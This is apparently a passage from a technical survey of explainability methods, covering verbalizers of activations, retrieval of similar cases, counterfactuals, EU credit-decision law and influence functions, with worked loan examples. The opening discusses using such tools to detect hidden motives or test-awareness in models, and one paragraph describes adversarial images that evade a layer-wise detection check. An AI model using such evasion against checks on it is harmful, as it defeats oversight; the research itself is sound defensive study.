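A verbalizer that names a secret word has picked up something real about the activation, but its text may also state what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a text saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state and may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second explains the state's role. If the first claim is enough, replacing the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

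The experiments with edited texts are a partial reply. Changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the rebuilt activation enough to change the model's answers, so words about a state's role can matter to the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld respond that such words raise the score if they move the rebuilt activation in the right direction, whether or not they are true. They also offer a weaker reading of the experiment, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers lose points. On that reading, the state affects the choice of number but need not be a belief about rewards.

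Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They write that nothing in the training objective ties the text to the meaning of the activation, and that a verbalizer could make inferences beyond what the activation contains. They recommend using the texts to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. Šekrst and Geld think this is sound advice for behaviour like the language switching, where researchers could search the training data. They argue that it helps least with hidden motives and unspoken awareness, because there is no independent record of either for a production model, yet detecting them is the main reason to use the method.

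Šekrst and Geld suggest that NLA users separate the part of a text that identifies a state from the part that explains its role, and then test the explanation by editing it. If the edit doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the explanation. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the target model's activation and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. To test an explanation that refers to unspoken awareness of being tested, they would need a behaviour that differs between a model that suspects a test and one that only recognises the format of an exam question.

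## Similar past cases and typical examples

A natural language autoencoder can invent details. A program that retrieves stored real cases can't, but the cases it picks may have little to do with how the model reached its output.

A developer sets up such a program by storing cases, such as a lender's past applicants, and choosing a distance, which is a rule for how different two cases are. For each new applicant, the program computes the distance to every stored case and shows the reader the nearest few with their outcomes. An outcome may be the model's output for that case, the decision on record, or what happened later, such as whether the person repaid. These can differ, so the reader needs to know which one they are seeing.

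The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by starting from solved ones. A system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises it to fit, and retains the result for next time. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) credit Caruana and colleagues with applying the idea to the internal representations of neural networks.

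### One applicant, four distances

Applicant 6 in the loan example has a stable income and a long credit history but not low debt. The model scores them 0.3 and declines them. Suppose the store holds the other seven applicants with the model's decisions. Three of them differ from applicant 6 in only one answer, so they tie as the closest cases. The model declined two of these (applicants 2 and 5) and approved the third (applicant 8). A display with room for one case would have to choose among the three arbitrarily, so it could show either a refusal or an approval.

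Distances that use the model can break the tie. The simplest is the difference between two applicants' scores. Another compares activations. Suppose the model is a small network whose last layer holds two numbers, A·B and C. The network multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.2 and adds 0.1 to get the score. The activation for applicant 6 is then (0, 1), and the contributions to the score are (0, 0.2).

| Distance from applicant 6 | Applicant 2: history only (declined) | Applicant 4: low debt and history (declined) | Applicant 5: income only (declined) | Applicant 8: all three (approved) |
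|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed answers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference in score | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Distance between activations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between contributions | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Of the three neighbours that differ in only one answer, applicant 2 is the closest on every distance that uses the model. Applicant 4 differs in two answers but is just as close on those distances. A loan officer might not think of applicants 4 and 6 as similar, so the neighbours that best reflect the model may not be the most convincing.

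If the search compares only activations, applicants 5 and 8 are equally far from the declined applicant, because a change in A·B counts as much as a change in C. Comparing contributions gives them different distances, because A·B affects the score two and a half times as much as C. A developer can also set the weights by hand. If a difference in debt counts half as much as other differences, applicant 8 becomes the nearest case, and the declined applicant sees someone who was approved.

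If the lender switches to the model that ignores debt, applicant 6 scores 0.8 and gets the loan. Ranking by score now puts applicant 8 first. Counting changed answers still returns applicants 2, 5 and 8, because the count does not use the model. Neighbours chosen without the model describe the data, and if their outcomes also come from old records, nothing in the display depends on the model. Such a display does not explain the model's decision, but it can still help a loan officer, because defaults among similar applicants are evidence about the current applicant.

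### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, use the name "twin system" for a neural network paired with a case retriever that works from the same dataset. The network makes the prediction, and the retriever finds cases to explain it, using feature weights taken from the network. They found 21 earlier twin systems. In one from 2005, Nugent and Cunningham fitted a local linear surrogate, much as LIME did 11 years later, but used its coefficients as weights for retrieving cases instead of showing them to the reader.

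Some twin systems use one set of weights for every input, and others compute new weights for each. A single set can't be right for the loan model, where income matters only to applicants with low debt. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), the same two researchers compared seven weighting methods. The best ones search on contributions, which for a linear model are

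cᵢ = xᵢ · wᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. A network has no single weight for each feature, so the program estimates the contributions with a method such as DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the layers. It does this for every stored case and for the new one, then looks for the most similar lists of contributions. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, explain that the neighbours then tend to share both the predicted class and the features that mattered to it.

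The researchers tested the weights by having the nearest cases vote on a class and measuring fidelity, meaning how often the vote matched the network's output. Across seven tabular datasets, a search without weights matched the network 91.1% of the time on average, a search with LIME's weights 93.3%, and a search on DeepLIFT contributions 99.0%. In five tests on images, searching on contributions instead of activations raised average fidelity from 84.9% to 99.6%.

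These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers first removed the training cases that the network misclassified. Agreement was lower when they kept those cases, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Also, in tasks with more than two classes, the program computes each feature's contribution to the class that the network predicted. The network's answer therefore helps determine the numbers used in the search, which makes agreement easier to reach. The paper describes twin systems as closer to justification than to an account of how the network decided.

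The retrieved cases can still help a developer guess why a model made a mistake. In one example, a network read a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest training images were zeros that look like sixes. Odd zeros in the training data may have caused the mistake. To find out, the developer would have to measure how those images affected the network during training, because similarity alone doesn't show that they did.

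The reader must also work out what a retrieved image has in common with the one being classified. The 2019 system could mark the most important region in both images. For a correctly classified 4, it marked the gap at the top, which distinguishes a 4 from a 9. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) looks for a more general way to add such marks.

*How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) describes retrievers that pick a case close to the decision boundary, because the most similar case may not be the most convincing. For example, a lender could justify approving applicant 8, who has a long credit history, by showing applicant 7, whom the model approved without one. This works only if the reader already agrees that a long history should help.

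### Comparing activations layer by layer

A search at one layer can't show whether the rest of the network processes the cases similarly. Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors searches at every layer. It records the network's activations for all the training examples, runs the new input through the network, and finds the k training examples with the most similar activations at each layer. Their experiments used k = 75.

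For each possible label j, the program then counts the neighbours that disagree:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

The program compares this count with the counts for a set of held-out examples whose labels are known. The credibility of a label is the share of those examples whose own label has at least as many disagreeing neighbours. Suppose the program finds five neighbours in each of three layers, and 12 of the 15 are pandas. The count for "panda" is 3. If 600 of 750 held-out images have a count of 3 or more, the credibility is 0.8. For a strange image whose best label has a count of 10, perhaps only 45 held-out images have a count of 10 or more, and the credibility is 0.06.

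Low credibility means that even the nearest cases give a prediction little support. Papernot and McDaniel gave a network trained on handwritten digits some images of letters, which it could only get wrong. The network's confidence averaged 33%, while credibility averaged 6%. When they gave a network trained on house numbers pictures of animals and vehicles, the averages were 52% and 15%. They also searched the test data for images where a label other than the recorded one had high credibility, and found several digits that people had labelled wrongly.

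In this method the neighbours determine the final label, so they are part of the new classifier's decision as well as an explanation of it. Accuracy on the digits hardly changed, from 99.2% for the network alone to 99.1%. A developer who keeps the network's own output can still show the neighbours, but they may support a different label.

Searching every layer can also help locate an error. When an attacker alters an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it, the image's neighbours at the early layers often still belong to the correct class, while those at the later layers belong to the wrong one. An attacker who knows about this check can get around it by making the image's early activations resemble those of another class. Papernot and McDaniel fooled the method this way on 19.6% of the handwritten digits and 70.0% of the house numbers, although many of the altered images looked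 ambiguous to people too.

Neighbours are weaker evidence about which part of an input mattered. An image network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had presented this as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images of basketball, which showed seven Black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air. The photograph resembles these images in skin colour, clothing, pose and the ball, and the list can't show which of these similarities the network used. The search also covered only the predicted class, so no other sport could appear.

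Cropping the photograph to remove the ball changed the label to "racket", and the nearest images became those of white tennis players on grass. The label change is better evidence that the ball mattered than either set of nearest images, because it shows the effect of changing the input. It does not rule out that skin colour also had an effect.

### A mixture of known cases

A list of neighbours doesn't tell the reader how well the cases together account for the new one. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, address this with SimplEx, which writes an activation as a weighted mix of stored activations:

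ĥ = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_C·h_C

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The program chooses them to minimize the distance ‖h − ĥ‖ between the real activation and the mix. The remaining distance is called the residual. If the rest of the network is linear, the same weights also mix the outputs, so a case with a weight of 0.6 supplies 60% of the reconstructed output. SimplEx therefore uses the last layer before the output.

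Suppose the lender's store holds only applicants 1, 7 and 8, whose activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The activation for applicant 6 is (0, 1), and the closest mix is half of applicant 1 and half of applicant 8, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The residual is 0.71, and the mix has a score of 0.45 instead of 0.3. The large residual shows that these cases can't account for the decision. Adding applicant 2 to the store reduces the residual to zero. But if applicant 4 is also in the store, SimplEx could divide the weight between applicants 2 and 4 in any way, including giving it all to one of them, because their activations are the same.

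Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, using a store of 100 patients, and on a digit classifier, using a store of 1,000 images. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, and using more than about five cases for each input helped little. Plain averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate and got worse with more cases, because irrelevant cases still counted toward the average.

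SimplEx also estimates which features of each stored case matter to the mix. To check these estimates, the researchers blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in the stored images and measured how much the residual grew. When they blacked out only a few pixels, the residual grew more than when they chose pixels with Integrated Gradients, an established attribution method. Because this test uses the network's own activations, it is better evidence of faithfulness than a reader's opinion of the marked pixels, though it covers only one layer.

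The store doesn't have to be the training data, so doctors can use patients they know. Crabbé and colleagues trained the cancer model on American patients and applied it to British ones, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. When the store contained American patients, large residuals identified the British patients better than the other methods they tried.

They also explained the model's wrong prediction for one British patient with two different stores. In the American store, the patient's closest matches had similar features and the model had classified all of them correctly, so a doctor with only this store would have had no reason to doubt the prediction. In the British store, the model had misclassified the most heavily weighted patient. Both mixes of patients approximated the same activation, but the British store was the better guide to this patient because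 similar patients in the two countries can have different outcomes.

### The trust score

Some researchers have reduced the comparison with past cases to a single number. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define the trust score of a prediction as

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) ÷ (distance to the predicted class)

Suppose a new applicant is at distance 4 from the nearest past applicant who repaid and distance 2 from the nearest who defaulted. If the classifier predicts a default, the trust score is 2. If it predicts repayment, the score is 0.5, a warning that the applicant looks more like those who defaulted. To keep one odd record from deciding the result, the program can first drop a share of each class, starting with the most isolated cases, those whose tenth-nearest neighbour is farthest away.

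Jiang and colleagues tested whether low trust scores identified errors and high ones identified correct predictions. On five small benchmark datasets, with three types of classifier, the trust score did both better than the classifier's own confidence. Its advantage shrank as they trained a digit classifier to be more accurate. On larger image datasets, it was little or no better than the network's confidence, even when they computed it from distances between the network's activations. They report an essentially negative result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images.

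The trust score uses the classifier mainly for its predicted class and measures distances to labelled training data. It therefore measures whether the predicted class matches the labels of the input's nearest neighbours, and a low score doesn't explain the prediction. A wrong prediction can still have a high score where classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would often be wrong.

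### Prototypes and criticisms

A reader who wants an overview of a whole dataset needs typical cases, called prototypes, rather than the neighbours of one input. Prototypes alone can give a false impression that the data are uniform. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, begins with a similarity k(x, z) that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become more different. It chooses prototypes that make this quantity small:

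MMD² = (average similarity within the data) − 2 · (average similarity between data and prototypes) + (average similarity within the prototypes)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of points differ. The middle term lowers MMD² when prototypes resemble many cases, and the last term raises it when prototypes resemble one another. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the program starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the case that lowers MMD² the most, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes.

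To find criticisms, the program computes for each case

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

As criticisms, the program picks cases where f is far from zero, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another. Suppose a lender has 100 past applicants, of whom 45 are like applicant 1, 45 are like applicant 8 and 10 are like applicant 6, and that similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. With two prototypes, the program chooses an applicant 1 and an applicant 8. In this example, f is a group's share of the applicants minus its share of the prototypes, so it is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 for each of the two large groups and 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for the third. The criticism is someone like applicant 6, because f is farthest from zero for that group, which neither prototype represents.

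The criticisms from photographs of dog breeds included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. In a pilot study, four people sorted new images into groups more accurately with prototypes and criticisms than with prototypes alone. In a talk on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) raised the small number of subjects as a problem.

Readers can easily mistake such a summary for an explanation of a classifier. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* applies MMD-critic to small photographs of objects and animals. Many of the criticisms for aeroplanes have white backgrounds, and the survey concludes from this that a sky background is important for the plane. But MMD-critic does not use a classifier's output, so the criticisms show only that planes on white backgrounds are unusual in the data. A classifier trained on these photographs might rely on the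 sky or ignore it. A developer could find out by replacing the sky in some photographs and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

Kim and colleagues leave similarities that depend on a model to future work. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) uses the classifier to select both kinds of example, based on how many small adversarial changes it takes to alter the classifier's decision. When people used these examples to assign images to classes, their accuracy was 57.1% with criticisms and 55.0% without. With examples from MMD-critic, it was 50.6% with criticisms and 53.2% without. The reported spread was about 3 percentage points for each figure, so this is weak evidence that criticisms help with the adversarial method and hurt with MMD-critic.

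### Retrieved cases in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on medical images applies a similar comparison to a network's activations. Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, explain a test that decides whether two groups of images differ. For groups of n and m images with average activations μ₁ and μ₂, the test computes

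S = n·m / (n + m) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

An image's score is how much S falls when the program leaves that image out. The reader sees the images with the highest scores, which separate the groups most, and those with the lowest, which make the groups look more alike.

The researchers first checked the scores by removing images, starting with the highest-scoring ones. As they did, the p-value rose, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike. This was almost certain to happen, because they had defined the scores by how removing images affects S. They then tested the scores on simple shapes, where they knew the right answer. One group had 200 squares, and the other had 40 squares and 160 ellipses. The typical ellipse had a positive score, and the typical square in the mixed group had a negative one. This is better evidence, because the definition of the scores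 doesn't involve shape. They also used photographs of healthy and diseased retinas, where nobody knows the correct score for each image. The high-scoring images had clear, distinctive patterns, and the low-scoring ones were more ambiguous.

Retrieval can serve as a control for trained explainers of language models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe features inside a language model. Because such an explainer might do well merely by remembering descriptions from its training, the paper compares it with a program that finds the training feature most similar to a new feature and returns the training feature's description unchanged. An explainer that did no better than this program would show little sign of reading the new feature. The program returns a description even when the most similar feature is not very similar, so anyone using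 it as an explainer would need to report the similarity too.

The passages researchers use to name a neuron are also retrieved cases, and they can mislead in the same way as prototypes. One GPT-2 XL neuron was labelled "days of the week", but in one sentence it did not respond to "Thursday". Including that sentence as a criticism would have shown readers that the label was too broad.

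## The nearest case with a different outcome

A refused applicant who sees similar past cases will mostly see other people who were refused. The closest case with the opposite outcome may be more useful. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, imagine an app that estimates whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. It tells an 80-kilogram man who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach that he is over. To explain this, the app could show him a similar man who was also over the limit, or one who differed only in that he took an hour and a half to drink the six units and was under the limit. The second case shows him that drinking more slowly would have made a difference.

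The contrasting case can be real or constructed. A nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar recorded case with a different outcome. A counterfactual, in the narrow sense used here, is a copy of the input altered so that the target model's output changes. Many researchers use "counterfactual" for both.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as a formula. For an input x, a target model f and a desired output y′, the counterfactual x′ solves

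min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered case is from the desired one. The second, d, measures how much the case has changed. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is small, the solution leaves x almost unchanged and misses the desired output, so the program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough. It uses the same optimiser that adjusts a model's weights in ordinary training, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

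For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median gap between people's values and the middle value. Suppose five people earn €20,000, €25,000, €30,000, €40,000 and €100,000. The middle value is €30,000, the gaps are €10,000, €5,000, €0, €10,000 and €70,000, and the MAD is €10,000. A rise of €5,000 then counts as a distance of 0.5, and would even if the richest person earned a million. Adding up absolute changes instead of their squares also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the advice shorter.

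### Real cases and constructed ones

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) prefers a real neighbour because it cannot be an impossible combination of features. It picks the nearest training example whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction for the original case. But the model may make the same prediction for both cases, and then the pair doesn't show what changes its output. *NICE* (2021) avoids this by using only neighbours that the model classifies correctly.

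Real neighbours also tend to differ from the input in too many ways. Keane and Smyth call a contrasting case good if it differs in at most two features. In nearly all of the 20 common datasets they examined, under 1% of the pairs with different outcomes met that standard. These percentages overstate the shortage somewhat, because each person needs only one good neighbour. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% of the 19 million pairs qualified, and those 285,000 pairs could be enough for 9,291 cases. In a credit dataset with 653 applications, however, the share rounded to zero.

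Some methods therefore start from real cases and adapt them. Keane and Smyth look for two recorded cases that differ in one or two features and have different outcomes, then try the same kind of change on the new case. NICE copies values from the nearest unlike neighbour into the input, one feature at a time, until the output changes. Suppose the lender's records contain no one like applicant 8, so the nearest approved case for applicant 6 is applicant 7, who has low debt but no long credit history. Copying low debt into applicant 6's details is enough for approval, so NICE can stop there and leave the irrelevant difference in credit history out of the explanation.

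A real neighbour is also someone's record, so showing it as an explanation can put that person's privacy at risk. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) studies this risk using attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

### Six refusals in the loan model

The table gives the nearest approved case for each declined applicant in the loan example. The last column gives the weights of a linear surrogate fitted to that applicant and the three people who differ from them in one answer.

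| Declined applicant | Nearest approved applicant | What would have to change | Surrogate's weights (income, debt, history) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none of the three | 7 | income and debt | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| 2: history only | 8 | income and debt | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| 3: low debt only | 7 | income | 0.5, 0, 0.2 |
| 4: low debt and history | 8 | income | 0.5, 0, 0.2 |
| 5: income only | 7 | debt | 0, 0.5, 0.2 |
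| 6: income and history | 8 | debt | 0, 0.5, 0.2 |

Applicant 6 needs only lower debt. Applicant 1 needs both a stable income and low debt, yet the surrogate for applicant 1 is

score ≈ 0.1 + 0.2·C

The surrogate gives weight only to credit history. This is exactly right for the four people it was fitted to, because neither income nor low debt changes applicant 1's score by itself. But if applicant 1 spent years building a credit history, the score would rise to 0.3 and the lender would still reject the application. The surrogate never scores anyone above 0.3, so it can't show any way to get approved.

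The weights describe how the score moves when one answer changes, while the contrasting case shows which changes would reverse the decision. A different baseline makes the two explanations more alike, but they still differ. Measured against applicant 7, applicant 1's Shapley values are −0.25 for income, −0.25 for debt and 0 for credit history. The nonzero values are on the right two features, but a reader could still conclude that fixing one of them would get the applicant halfway to a different decision, when it would leave the score at 0.1.

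### Cases that differ and still get the same outcome

Applicant 1 might also want to know that a long credit history would not have helped. "Even if you had a long credit history, we would have declined you" is a semi-factual, which describes a case that differs from the input but gets the same outcome. According to *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), a semi-factual is more convincing the further it lies from the input, whereas a counterfactual should be close. One family of methods from 2006 looks for a same-outcome case between the input and its nearest unlike neighbour.

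Semi-factuals can mislead people about what matters to an outcome. Aryal and Keane describe experiments by McCloy and Byrne about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People who read that he would also have reacted to the banana split judged his choice of dessert to be less of a cause of the reaction. For applicant 1, "even with a stable income, we would have declined you" is true, but it suggests that income is unimportant, although it is half of what the applicant needs. Aryal and Keane's criteria for a good semi-factual exclude cases like this, where the outcome depends on a subtle interaction with another feature.

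Three years later, Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, proposed adding to the explanation the feature that keeps the outcome the same. In their example, a borrower asked for $20,000 and could have had $65,000 because of a fair credit score. The program raises the loan amount in steps and looks for another feature whose contribution grows as the loan amount's contribution falls. In a study with 15 people, participants chose the longer explanation as more useful 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for refused ones. This is evidence only that the longer explanations are plausible. The method also removes interactions between features before comparing contributions. In the loan model, that would hide the answer, because without the interaction between debt and income, debt's contribution is the same whatever the applicant's income.

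### Different advice for the same person

A refused applicant often has several contrasting cases to choose from. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset, and their advice varied widely. Each piece of advice can be correct, because algorithms measure closeness differently and many stop at the first acceptable answer.

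When several changes would each have reversed a decision, a lender can choose which one to disclose. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells a woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it if she had been a man. A counterfactual that changes only race or gender proves that the model's decision depends on it, but as Wachter and colleagues point out, one that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

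Hinns and colleagues found that auditors would struggle to catch this. In one test on census data, the provider claimed to pick the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten explanations all fit the stated rule, but eight of the first 100 did not. When the provider claimed to minimise distance instead, the deception showed within the first ten explanations, because distances rarely tie. Detection is harder for an auditor who doesn't know the program's random seed. In 25 of 100 comparisons between runs, the run that avoided sensitive features made fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one.

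The usual reply is to show several different cases, and *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reviews ways to choose them. Showing several cases helps people whose needs the lender can't guess, but a lender who chooses one case selectively can choose several selectively too. Hinns and colleagues put more trust in fixing the procedure in advance, including the rule for breaking ties. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, would let people test a limited number of changes of their own, so the woman in the example could enter "male" and see whether the decision changed.

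### Changes that are impossible or out of reach

Wachter and colleagues got impossible cases when they tested their method on a network they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT, an admission exam. With a plain squared distance, the search gave race fractional and negative values, although the data recorded it only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's earlier grade average went from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Scaling each feature by its spread brought the grades back to normal. The problem is worse for images, because the smallest change that alters a network's output is often invisible to people, and a picture that looks identical to the original explains nothing.

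Other changes produce valid data but are impossible for the person to make. Even with the better distance, the search found that two Black students would have had an average predicted grade with a higher LSAT score and a different race. Many later programs let the user lock such features. State and colleagues' method accepts any linear condition, so a user could require that age never falls or that debt stays below half of income. Conditions can also link features that the original formula treats as independent. For example, a new job may raise someone's income and reset their years in employment.

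However, locking a feature can hide information that people need to contest a decision. Huang and Grote separate recourse, which is about getting a better decision next time, from contesting the decision already made. Advice to change race is useless for recourse, but someone contesting a decision needs to know that a different race would have changed it, and a lock on race hides this. A lender could run the search with and without the locks and disclose both results.

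Huang and Grote also doubt that a single counterfactual helps much in finding errors in the data. Wachter and colleagues had hoped it would direct people to the entries worth checking. It does if the wrong entry is among the features it changes. If the lender has recorded someone's debt wrongly and the counterfactual involves only a higher income, the person has no reason to check the debt.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) takes another approach and trains the target model itself so that its counterfactuals are plausible and within reach.

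### Advice that expires

If the lender tells applicant 5 to reduce their debt and then raises its threshold to 0.7, the applicant can follow the advice and still be turned down. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. They generated advice for people a neural network had classed unfavourably, then tested it on 200 changed versions of the network. Some versions had slightly different weights, and others had new training data, a new random start or a new architecture.

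Across four datasets, cases found by a search like Wachter and colleagues' still got the favourable outcome from 52% to 68% of the changed models. The nearest recorded case with a favourable outcome still got it from 82% to 95%. The table shows the results for a credit dataset from FICO, including three methods designed to withstand model changes. Distance is the average change per feature, in MADs.

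| Method | Advice still works | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest change | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest recorded case | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS: tests each candidate on networks with slightly altered weights | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE: tests each candidate on 32 retrained networks | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX: moves towards a recorded case where the output is stable | 100% | 0.96 |

Advice that stays valid when the model changes usually requires the person to change more. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) had found the same trade-off across equally good models. APΔS seems to avoid it here, but on a breast-cancer dataset its cases stayed valid after 94% of small changes to the weights and only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. RobX was the most consistent, averaging at least 99.9% on all four datasets. These averages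 weight every kind of change equally, but a real lender may make mostly one kind.

The smallest change also leaves the person little room for error, because it ends just past the decision boundary. Someone who falls slightly short of the recommended values may get the same outcome as before. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists robustness to such shortfalls separately from robustness to model changes. A lender could deal with retraining more simply by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if its model changes.

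### What EU law requires of an automated credit decision

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a person can demand after such a decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

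The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if the system is complex. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and it must be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the result. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step.

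The Court wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This supports counterfactuals but does not require them, and it leaves open whether one is enough. Telling applicant 6 that low debt would have led to approval does not reveal that the lender also used income, so a cautious lender would add a list of the data it used. The words "actually applied" are another reason to check each counterfactual on the target model when the search has used a surrogate.

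A company also cannot refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets or other people's data. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The judgment therefore rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. If a lender showed applicants a real person's record as the nearest case, that person's privacy would have to be weighed in the same way, which is a practical reason to prefer a constructed case.

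## Training examples that influenced an output

If a lender trained its model on past applicants' records, some of those records influenced each decision the model now makes. A developer can look for the training examples whose removal before training would have changed a particular output.

The direct way to test whether a training example influenced an output is to remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example requires a separate training run for each, so researchers estimate the effect from the model they already have. Similarity alone isn't enough to identify influential examples. A past applicant who closely resembles a new one may have had almost no effect, because the model learned the same thing from a hundred others, while one unusual record may have shifted many decisions.

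### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics to estimate the effect of removing one training example. They calculate how the model would change if the example counted slightly more in training, then scale the result.

Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss, a measure of error, as small as possible:

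R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ) instead of R(θ), and the best parameters move by some small amount Δ. To find Δ, we need the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. The gradient is zero at the lowest point of any smooth loss.

The gradient of R was therefore zero before the change. After the parameters move by Δ, it is about H · Δ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. At the new lowest point, this has to cancel the extra pull from z. Writing g(z) for the gradient of z's loss,

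H · Δ + ε · g(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the original average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The loss on the output being explained, z′, then changes by roughly its own gradient times Δ:

change in loss on z′ ≈ (1/n) · g(z′) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

A positive result means that the loss on z′ would have been higher without z, so z helped. A language model's loss is low when it gives a text high probability, so without z the model would have given z′ a lower probability.

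### The mean of 1, 2 and 9

The simplest case is a model with one parameter that predicts the same number every time. If its training data are 1, 2 and 9 and its loss is ½(θ − z)², the best prediction is the mean, 4. The gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the Hessian is 1. The formula estimates that removing the 9 would change the prediction by −5/3, or about −1.67. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5, a change of −2.5.

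| Number removed | New prediction | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | +1 | +0.67 |
| 9 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.67 |

The estimates are too small because they use the Hessian of the full dataset. The 9 contributes a third of that curvature, so removing it leaves only two thirds, and the mean moves further than estimated. Dividing −1.67 by ⅔ gives the exact change, −2.5. Koh and Liang's derivation initially includes this correction but drops it because it has little effect when ε is small. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers it is only 0.1% too small. Even with three numbers, the estimates rank their effects correctly.

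The step from parameters to loss can add a second error. Suppose the right answer for a new case is 3. The loss is ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5, and the formula predicts that removing the 9 would lower it by 1.67, which is impossible because this loss cannot be negative. The model's prediction actually drops past 3 to 1.5, and the loss rises to 1.125. The formula fails here because it is meant for small changes, and the 9 is a third of the data.

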